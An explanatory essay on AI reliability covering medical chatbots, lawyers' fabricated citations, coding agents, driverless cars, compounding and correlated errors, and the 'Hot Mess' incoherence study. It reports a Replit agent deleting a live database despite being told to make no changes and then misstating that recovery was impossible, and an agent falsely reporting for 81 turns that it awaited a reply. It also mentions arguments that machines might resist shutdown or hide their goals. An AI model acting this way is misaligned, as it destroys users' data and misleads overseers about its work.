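The transcripts show where communication between people and the models failed. The models' responses included a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of cases, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. The models gave an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, a third of which were correct, and people were hardly better than chance at picking the correct ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in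 nearly the same words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

Developers could not have foreseen this from their usual tests. On some topics the models scored above 80 percent on medical exam questions, while fewer than 20 percent of the people using them got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients, played by another language model, also did better than real people, and their results varied less. The three chatbots tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. But a higher exam score would not show that they do, so each new model would need another trial with people.

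More encouragingly, a study by Cotte and colleagues found that a tool built specifically for assessing symptoms made patients less uncertain and steered them towards more suitable care (summarised in Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*).

Google's medical chatbot, AMIE, has also been tested with real patients. Between April and November 2025, 98 people at a Boston hospital discussed their symptoms with it before seeing a doctor. Other doctors supervised every conversation and never had to stop one for safety, but they noted one hallucination and clarified a clinical point in five cases, according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*. Libnanews' *AMIE* notes that the clinic had already screened out emergencies and that the trial excluded pregnant patients and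 psychiatric complaints. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) adds that the study had no comparison group and that Google's parent company paid for it.

The trial had no safety stops in 98 conversations, but the true rate could still be as high as about three percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a clinic that saw 10,000 patients a year would have about 300 safety stops. The trial was a sensible early step, with a doctor present to limit the harm from a mistake, but it was far too small to show that the system would be safe without one.

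Doctors who check a chatbot's work may not save much effort. Researchers at Dartmouth had six language models draft replies to real, anonymised messages from patients. The drafts were more empathetic than the doctors' own replies, but they contained errors and jumped to diagnoses without asking the follow-up questions a doctor would. Some of the doctors said they did not want to use the models, according to Connecticut Public's *Dartmouth study finds AI can help doctors sound more empathetic, but overdiagnoses* (2026).

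### An AI that checks clinicians

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, clinicians examine patients and make the decisions, while a language model checks their notes for mistakes in the background. A green mark means the model found no concern, a yellow mark means there is a comment the clinician can choose to read, and a red mark opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

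*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians reviewed samples of the notes and found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. The researchers calculated that it prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. These figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. An unreliable tool can still be worth using when the people it assists make that many errors.

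The clinicians also seem to have learned from the tool. The share of their visits that triggered a red warning fell from 45 percent at the start to 35 percent by the end. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. Several of them worked for OpenAI, which supplied the model, and others worked for Penda.

Fewer errors in the notes did not lead to a measurable gain for patients. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they felt no better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group, according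 to ReachMD. That difference was not significant either, although the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the quality of decisions improved.

Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so even a useful tool would be unlikely to change these figures much. With only about 100 treatment failures in each group, the trial could have missed a rise or fall of a fifth in failures. It does suggest that the tool was not causing frequent or serious harm.

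### Invented citations and wrong news

Lawyers who use chatbots for research sometimes cite cases that do not exist. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in the first widely reported example, Mata v. Avianca. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for an opening brief in which 21 of the 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about such filings, and by the end of 2025 it held more than 500.

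Like all incident lists, his can't show how often the problem occurs. Nobody knows how many court filings lawyers draft with AI, and a case enters the database only if a judge notices the invented material and mentions it in a decision. The count has risen quickly, but lawyers' use of chatbots has risen too, and judges have learned what to look for.

The cases are better evidence about human checking. They show that a person responsible for the final text may still not read it closely. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify their citations, and looking one up takes a minute or two. Yet filings with invented cases kept appearing for years after the first fines made the news. Paid experts outside the courts make the same mistake. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that cited nonexistent works and included a made-up quotation from a court.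 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee.

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. The sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31 percent, and 20 percent had major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts.

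Those rates are high, but they may not hold for ordinary use, because journalists chose the questions and the sample does not reflect what people usually ask. Many of the problems concerned attribution rather than facts. The study also did not compare the chatbots with the alternative, which for many readers is a headline, a search result or a friend's account of the story. The answers date from mid-2025, before several generations of newer models. The study is good evidence that the chatbots of that time often made mistakes about the news, but not that their users ended up worse informed.

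### Software

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he later recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

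Nobody can derive a failure rate from one deletion, but the case shows why severity depends on more than the model. Pan and colleagues list excessive permissions and the lack of a way to undo changes among the usual causes of unsafe actions by agents. A mistaken command does little harm if the agent can reach only a test copy. Replit's remedy was of this kind, and it works whether or not the next model follows instructions better. (Agents that get around such limits pose a different problem, which a later section takes up.)

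Results from larger studies of programmers look much better. A July 2026 study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers whose output doubled with AI tools. The merge rate (the share of their changes accepted into the main code) stayed flat, as did the revert rate (the share later undone). If the tools had been filling the code with obvious faults, reviewers should have rejected or undone a larger share of the changes.

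If the revert rate stays the same while the number of changes doubles, the number of failures doubles too. A team that went from 100 changes a month to 200, and kept undoing 2% of them, would undo four a month instead of two. Its engineers would need twice as much time for repairs even though the tools were no worse. The revert rate also leaves out faults that nobody has found, including security holes that may be discovered only when someone exploits them.

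Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that software releases did not grow as much as coding activity. People still have to decide what to build, test the code and fit it into existing software. This slows the gains from AI, but it also means that much of the extra code, along with its faults, has not reached users. The delay protects users only if somebody is testing the code in the meantime.

### Self-driving cars

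Driving has the best records of any field, since companies count miles, police and insurers record crashes, and the results can be compared with those of human drivers. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death (95 percent confidence interval, 39 to 99 percent). They also had 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections.

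The interval around the figure for serious injuries is wide because such crashes are rare. Deaths are even rarer, so the study provides almost no evidence about them, though its evidence about injuries is strong. Roughly 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, and at that rate human drivers would have caused less than one death over the distance in the study. Waymo would need about 250 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its cars kill fewer people per mile than the national average.

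Critics can also object that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, whereas Waymo runs new, well-maintained vehicles. An analysis of insurance claims by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90 percent fewer than people driving recent models with modern safety features. Waymo staff took part in the analysis for both studies. The insurance study used claims records, but the crash study took Waymo's crashes from reports the company files with the federal road-safety agency, and used police-reported data only for the human benchmark.

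Waymo's cars still make mistakes that a competent driver would not. In 2025 the company recalled its software because cars had hit gates and chains, and again because they had driven past stopped school buses. Cars can have faults like these and still have a low average crash rate, and parents near a school will reasonably care more about whether the cars stop for school buses than about the average.

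Waymo's record also can't be generalised to the whole industry. IEEE Spectrum describes a June 2022 crash in which a car from its rival Cruise wrongly predicted what an oncoming car would do, braked in the middle of a left turn and was hit by the other car. In March 2023 another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and had rejected a laser sensor's correct reading. On another occasion, about 20 Cruise cars lost their connection to the control centre and blocked traffic. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street, and California suspended the company's permits. Both companies were running driverless cars in the same city at the time, so the difference in their records must come partly from how each built and operated its cars.

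The essay's author also argued that driverless technology moves human error from the road into the code, where it is harder to find, rather than removing it. She was right about the Cruise crashes, but Waymo's later figures suggest that moving the errors can also make them much rarer. She opposed any ban or pause and asked for stricter oversight.

### What the better records have in common

The systems with good records worked under narrower conditions. Waymo's cars drive only in areas that the company has mapped and tested, and AMIE was used with patients whom a clinic had already screened. Penda wrote its local disease patterns and Kenyan treatment guidelines into the tool's instructions. A general chatbot, by contrast, takes any question from anyone, and its developer cannot test it on more than a tiny part of what people will ask. A good record under narrow conditions is also little evidence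 of how a system will perform under different ones, so Waymo's results in Phoenix are of little use in predicting how its cars would handle a snowstorm in Boston.

Operators with good records also expanded in stages. Penda had reviewers examine 100 cases from an early version of its tool before building the next version, which it then gave to only some of its clinicians. In testing, the tool raised so many red warnings about incomplete medical histories that clinicians might have begun to ignore all red warnings, so Penda relaxed the threshold. It could make such changes while few patients depended on the tool. If it had started with every clinic in the country, thousands of clinicians might have learned to dismiss the warnings because of the same mistake.

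Narayanan and Kapoor think that caution of this kind is normal. They argue that safety already strongly limits how fast AI is adopted in highly consequential work, and they cite self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because companies could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. Epic's tool is hard to reconcile with their view, because deciding who may have sepsis is highly consequential work, and the tool reached hundreds of hospitals before outsiders had properly evaluated it. One likely reason for the difference is that a car's failures are easier to see. A car that hits a bus makes the news the same day, but hospital staff may never learn that an alert should have appeared for a patient who was already very ill.

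Independent checking is therefore more important where failures are hard to see. Researchers needed access to full patient records to discover how many cases Epic's tool missed. Checks by users are weaker because users may be in a hurry or lack the knowledge to spot the mistake, as the lawyers and the people in the chatbot study showed.

Accountability seems to help when the responsible party can change the system. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline can correct or withdraw the chatbot. Waymo is responsible for its cars' crashes and can update the whole fleet. But a lawyer fined for relying on a model's errors cannot repair the model, so other lawyers still get the same tool.

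None of this proves that these conditions cause the good results. Nobody has assigned the conditions to companies at random, and a careful company may do well for other reasons, such as better engineers. Companies with good results are also more eager to publish them.

Still, the records give some support to the view that an operator can reduce harm by expanding more slowly, if it uses the time to look for faults. Time alone did little to help the hospitals that used Epic's sepsis tool. In August 2025, seven years after Epic released the original version and four years after the Michigan researchers published their results, more than 100 health care organisations were still using it.

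## How single errors grow into large failures

The second premise of the runaway-train argument is about errors that pass into later steps or other systems before anyone stops them. Such errors are worse than those of Epic's sepsis tool, which missed many patients. Missing one patient did not cause the tool to miss the next, so the harm grew only in proportion to its use.

### Errors in series

Suppose a task has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The agent succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If it corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 leaves an uncorrected mistake, and the chance of success rises to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent.

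*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out an encouraging implication of the same formula, which is that small gains in accuracy per step can make much longer tasks feasible. An agent with accuracy *p* on each step can complete about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps with success rate *s*. At 99 percent accuracy it has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent, 693.

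In tests, agents repair fewer than nine in ten of their mistakes. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs in *When to Intervene?*. Agents recovered without help from 54.8 percent of errors on desktop and browser tasks, and from 32.8 percent on a separate set of web tasks. In the 100-step example, those repair rates would give success rates of about 64 and 51 percent. The repair rate also depends on the model. On the desktop and browser tasks, one model repaired 46 percent of its errors and another repaired 66 percent.

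Agents fix a mistake more easily when they are alerted to it. In *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, agents with access to documentation recovered from just over half of execution errors, which often produce an error message. They never recovered from leaving out part of the task, since a missing step produces no message.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some files. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner" instead of looking him up, sent the question to someone else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two of its observations showed what had gone wrong, but it acted on neither.

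Wang and colleagues also traced the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72 percent of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the final failure, and in 88 percent of those, no agent acted on it. These figures rely on annotations by a language model. They suggest that many of the uncorrected errors were detectable, but because the sample includes only failed runs, it cannot show how often agents correct their errors.

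### Where the multiplication goes wrong

The figures of 37 and 90 percent assume that every step has the same chance of failure, whatever happened before it. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a deliberately easy task, in which a model looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because the text the model had to read grew longer. It fell further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of the model's earlier answers, so one mistake made others more likely. Larger models had the same weakness, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) also found that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent.

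But the formula can be too pessimistic when errors cluster in a few tasks. If an agent gets every step wrong on one task in 100 and every step right on the other 99, its average accuracy per step is 99 percent, and it also completes 99 percent of its tasks.

Researchers disagree about whether real agents' risk of failure stays constant during a task. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the risk is roughly constant for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would then square the chance of success, so 80 percent would become 64 percent. Gus Hamilton later fitted a more flexible curve to the data, and Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk probably falls during a task.

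Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the curve of success rate against task length cannot establish that an agent's risk of failure falls as it works through a task. If some tasks are harder than others, the overall risk can seem to decline even when the risk within each task is constant. Among longer tasks, the agent already fails nearly all the hard ones, so extra length mostly lowers its success on the easy ones. Zhao then used repeated runs of the same tasks and found evidence against a falling risk for five leading models in an older METR data set. That result depends on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data, and in METR's newer data it changes depending on how people's working times were estimated.

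Designers can also stop errors from multiplying by checking every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. For each move, the system asked a model repeatedly until one answer had come up three more times than any other. If each answer had an independent one percent chance of being wrong, this method would choose a wrong move about once in 970,000 steps.

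Few tasks outside puzzles divide into small steps with one right answer each, and voting fails if the voters make the same mistakes. Still, the result shows that long chains of imperfect steps can succeed.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. He called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. A system has interactive complexity if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It has tight coupling if a failure in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in, because the process has no slack and cannot easily pause.

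Perrow thought the problem was the combination of complexity and tight coupling. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely harms another before someone fixes it. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so its operators can prepare for the ways it might fail. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, but tight coupling requires them to follow central instructions at once, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could do both. Adding safety devices might not help, because they also add parts that can interact.

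Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, had an accident of this kind on 1 August 2012. Its trading software was conventional and did not use AI. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructs what happened:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
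2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function.
3. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers.
4. When trading opened, customer orders activated Power Peg on that server. Without its counter, the program went on buying and selling after it had filled the orders.

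The program turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The accident was complex in Perrow's sense because a change from 2005 combined with a server missed during the 2012 update. It was tightly coupled because the orders reached the market immediately and nothing stopped them automatically. While the system was still trading, staff tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

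Knight had some warning. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but the company had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied to Perrow. From the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which did hazardous work with very few accidents. On a carrier, officers give the orders in routine periods, but in an emergency the people with the most relevant knowledge take over, and even a junior sailor can halt flight operations. These crews seemed to combine central control with improvisation, which Perrow had thought impossible.

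The crews' example is hard to copy with AI, because they practised constantly on equipment that changed slowly. When a supplier replaces its model every few months, a company's staff have little time to learn how each one fails. The political scientist Scott Sagan also found, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), that the American nuclear forces had come closer to accidents than their good record suggested.

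Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues argued that both schools confused reliable parts with a safe system, since an accident can happen when every part works as designed. Leveson also thought Perrow was too pessimistic because he treated duplicate parts as the engineer's main defence. Engineers can remove complexity and loosen coupling instead. For example, air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart that there is time to correct one pilot's mistake.

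The Knight case supports Leveson more than Perrow. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Brokers were already legally required to have automatic limits, and Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule (SEC, 2013). But Perrow is right that nobody can list every harmful combination in advance. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when it accidentally traded on test data. It then guarded against that particular mistake, but the next one had a different cause.

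### Many users of one model

Knight's fault started in software that only Knight ran. Many companies now rely on the same few language models, so a fault in one model can affect every company that uses it at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a one percent chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about ten companies fail each day, and insurers and repair firms can plan for that. If the failures all come from one shared fault, all 1,000 companies fail together on about one day in 100. The average number of failures is the same, but help is much harder to find when every company needs it on the same day.

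Single errors in ordinary software have already grown into large failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in several countries.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that using different models gives less protection than one might expect. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions both got wrong in two public sets of multiple-choice answers.

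| Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds, the most accurate models are also the least useful as backups for one another.

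Random choice is a low standard, though, because almost all models are prone to certain wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this in comparing 38 models on ten benchmarks and still found excess agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the excess averaged 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. (The paper measured similarity by how much a compression program could shorten two models' texts when it processed them together.) Some variety therefore helps, but even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than chance would explain.

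In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 trials in which one AI agent passed work to another. When the agents were two copies of the same small model, both failed in 90 percent of the cases where either failed. Replacing one copy with a different model reduced this overlap, but choosing that model from a different company made no clear further difference.

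This matters most when one agent is supposed to back up the other. Suppose each fails on 10 percent of tasks. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1 percent. With the overlap that Bhardwaj and colleagues measured, both would fail on about 9.5 percent, so the second agent would add almost no protection. But in a chain where both have to succeed, the same overlap raises the chance of success from 81 to about 89 percent.

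Some evidence suggests that single errors can be contained. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) had three AI components vote on the hazard codes for chemicals, and the vote corrected 36 of 37 individual failures. But the test covered only seven substances, and chance could easily explain why the failures rarely coincided.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared model can do harm even without a sudden breakdown. In their theoretical model, two firms hire from the same pool. Each may do best by using the most accurate algorithm, but if both use it, they may hire worse people overall than if each had relied on its own, less accurate judgement. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, both firms reject her, whereas a second, independent opinion might have caught the mistake.

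Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real résumés. When each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had picked applicants at random, that share would have been about 0.3 percent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable. The simulation partly supports Kleinberg and Raghavan. Firms did worst when they all used the same model. But they did best with each AI company's latest model, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, so greater accuracy can make up for some loss of variety.

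### Why checkers miss more as systems improve

If models cannot reliably check one another, people may have to. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Few people can stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. They also lose the skills they need to take over, because they rarely use them. As the automation improves, they get less practice and the cases left to them become harder.

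Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the first part of this with AI in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022). He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations they received. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its advice more readily, and made less accurate final judgements than recruiters with the worse AI.

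Training may not be enough to prevent this. In a 2025 experiment in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave diagnostic advice from a language model to 44 doctors who had taken a course on AI. Doctors who received only correct advice scored about 85 percent, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73 percent. The experiment did not test whether better systems make doctors less careful.

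There is also early evidence that people's skills fade when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth 28.4 percent of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

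Harm can fall even when checking weakens, if the system makes few enough mistakes. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 10 percent of cases and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, so 2 percent of cases go wrong. If an improved system makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases and complacent reviewers catch only 30 percent of them, 1.4 percent go wrong. But if the improvement only halves the mistakes, to 5 percent, and reviewers now catch half, 2.5 percent go wrong. Operators therefore need to measure what reviewers miss, for example by planting known errors in the cases they review, because without testing they have little reason to believe that reviewers catch rare mistakes.

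### What contains a failure

The best protection against unexpected errors is a limit that works whatever their cause. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires and using a separate program, which the agent cannot alter, to check every action before it takes effect. This program should compare each action with what the original user permitted. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents passed work down a hierarchy. In some of these, longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions, even as the agents completed more of their tasks.

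Reversible actions give people time to notice a mistake. An agent can move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or hold a payment for an hour before sending it. Restoring the agent itself is less useful. Wang and colleagues judged that returning an agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. A restored agent may also repeat a payment it has already made.

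A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when its activity passes a set limit, such as a number of deletions an hour or a sum of money. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where its unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that a large volume was building up, but the screen did not display the limits and could not stop the orders.

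Circuit breakers also have drawbacks. A limit set too low interrupts legitimate work, and people may respond by switching the breaker off. Stopping immediately can be unsafe too. Unlike a trading program, which can halt at any time, a car on a motorway first has to reach the hard shoulder. Designers therefore have to decide in advance how a system should stop safely.

Using varied systems makes it less likely that they will all fail together. An operator should choose a backup by testing whether it fails on the same tasks as the main system, since the company name is a poor guide to this. Variety also has drawbacks, because the second-best model makes more mistakes and each extra system adds connections that can fail. It is most valuable for backups and checkers, which don't help when they make the same mistake as the main system.

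### Which deployments are dangerous

An agent is dangerous when it can change live systems, acts faster than anyone can check, and takes actions that nobody can undo. Agents that trade, move money or administer computer networks have all these traits unless their operators add limits. So do coding agents that release software to users without a test stage. The danger is greater if many organisations use the same model for such work, or if the agent's only checker is another copy of itself.

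With most chatbots, one error does not automatically trigger others faster than people can intervene. A symptom chatbot can give the same bad advice to thousands of people, which is a serious harm, but bad advice to one patient does not cause bad advice to the next. Résumé screening can exclude the same people everywhere, but slowly enough for firms to review the results and change their decisions. The tool at Penda's clinics only comments on a clinician's notes, so its mistakes have no effect unless the clinician acts on them.

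Driverless cars fall in between. A car has to brake before anyone at a control centre could react, and a whole fleet shares the same software. But a crash usually affects only one street, and the company can take the other cars off the road.

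## Whether the danger lies in crude systems or capable ones

According to the runaway-train argument, AI is crude and is likely to cause a disaster. These claims seem to conflict, because a system that keeps making mistakes may look too weak to do great harm. The remedy depends on where the harm comes from. If it comes from incompetence, more capable systems will reduce it, and delay keeps the worse ones in use. If it comes from skill in pursuing the wrong goal, more capable systems will increase it unless somebody also corrects the goal.

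### Two views of the danger

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thinks people worry about the wrong thing when they fear that computers will become too clever. He said the trouble is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world" (UW CSE, *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). Melanie Mitchell's book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* includes a similar statement: "Machine stupidity creates a tail risk" (quoted in Goodreads, *Artificial Intelligence Quotes*). A tail risk is a small chance of a very large loss. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, has argued that an unreliable system can be dangerous without being very intelligent if people use it widely or give it enough power.

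On this view, the harm depends on how much authority people give a system. Knight Capital's trading program had little or no intelligence, but it did great damage because the company had connected it directly to the market. Crude systems can therefore cause large failures, but they are fairly easy to confine because they can't extend their own reach. Knight's program could trade only through the connections it already had.

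Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries about capable machines. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he argues that a machine built to achieve a fixed objective will do harm if people specify the objective badly, and that a more capable machine will do more harm because it is better at achieving that objective. He compares the problem to that of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Such a machine might also resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its objective afterwards.

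In 2015, Domingos and his colleague Dan Weld accepted part of this worry. They agreed that computers might misinterpret people's directions and that a machine with general intelligence would need safeguards, though they thought such a machine was a long way off.

### Consistent and erratic errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to test which kind of failure to expect. They reasoned that a system pursuing the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, whereas a "hot mess" should go wrong differently each time. Statisticians already have a way to separate the two:

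error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The researchers define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

incoherence = (sum of variance over all questions) / (sum of error over all questions)

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100 and each of three models answers twice. The error is the average squared distance from 100.

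| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 and 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 98 and 114 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 90 and 110 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

All three models have the same error. The first is consistently wrong, the third is erratic but right on average, and the second is a mixture. (This differs from the Princeton consistency score, which would rate an agent that gives a different wrong answer every time as perfectly consistent, because it always fails.)

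For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured how far a model's probabilities for the possible answers were from the correct answer, and split that distance into bias and variance in the same way. Two other ways of calculating the split gave similar patterns.

### What the tests found

Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They generally ran each question at least 30 times. For the software repairs, they recorded which automatic checks the code passed on each run and measured how far this was from passing them all. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The work was done in summer 2025, so it does not cover the stronger models of 2026.

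Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, on every set of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every run when asked about disconnection. Models reason longer about hard questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To check this, the researchers split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length for that question. Incoherence was substantially higher in the group with longer reasoning, although accuracy was about the same.

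Telling a model to reason for longer, however, made its answers more accurate and, for every model except Sonnet 4, slightly less incoherent. Length alone therefore doesn't seem to cause the incoherence. A model may instead reason for unusually long on runs that have already gone wrong.

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions, but equally or more erratic on the hardest questions, where the trend was noisy.

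The researchers also trained small models from scratch to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. In a survey, one group ranked animals, famous humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to rank those the first group considered more intelligent as less coherent, but these rankings were only impressions.

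Averaging reduces erratic errors. In the middle row of the table, averaging 16 answers would cut the variance from 64 to 4 and the error from 100 to 40, leaving the bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini by averaging up to 32 of its answers. They point out that the method is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because the world usually can't be reset for another attempt.

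They concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, Domingos is closer to the truth than Russell.

### Objections to the study

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues that the share of a model's error that comes from variance is a poor measure of danger. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It counts as highly incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, yet it almost never goes wrong and might pursue a harmful goal very effectively. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. RobertM also objects that the study largely assumes away models that deceive people about their goals.

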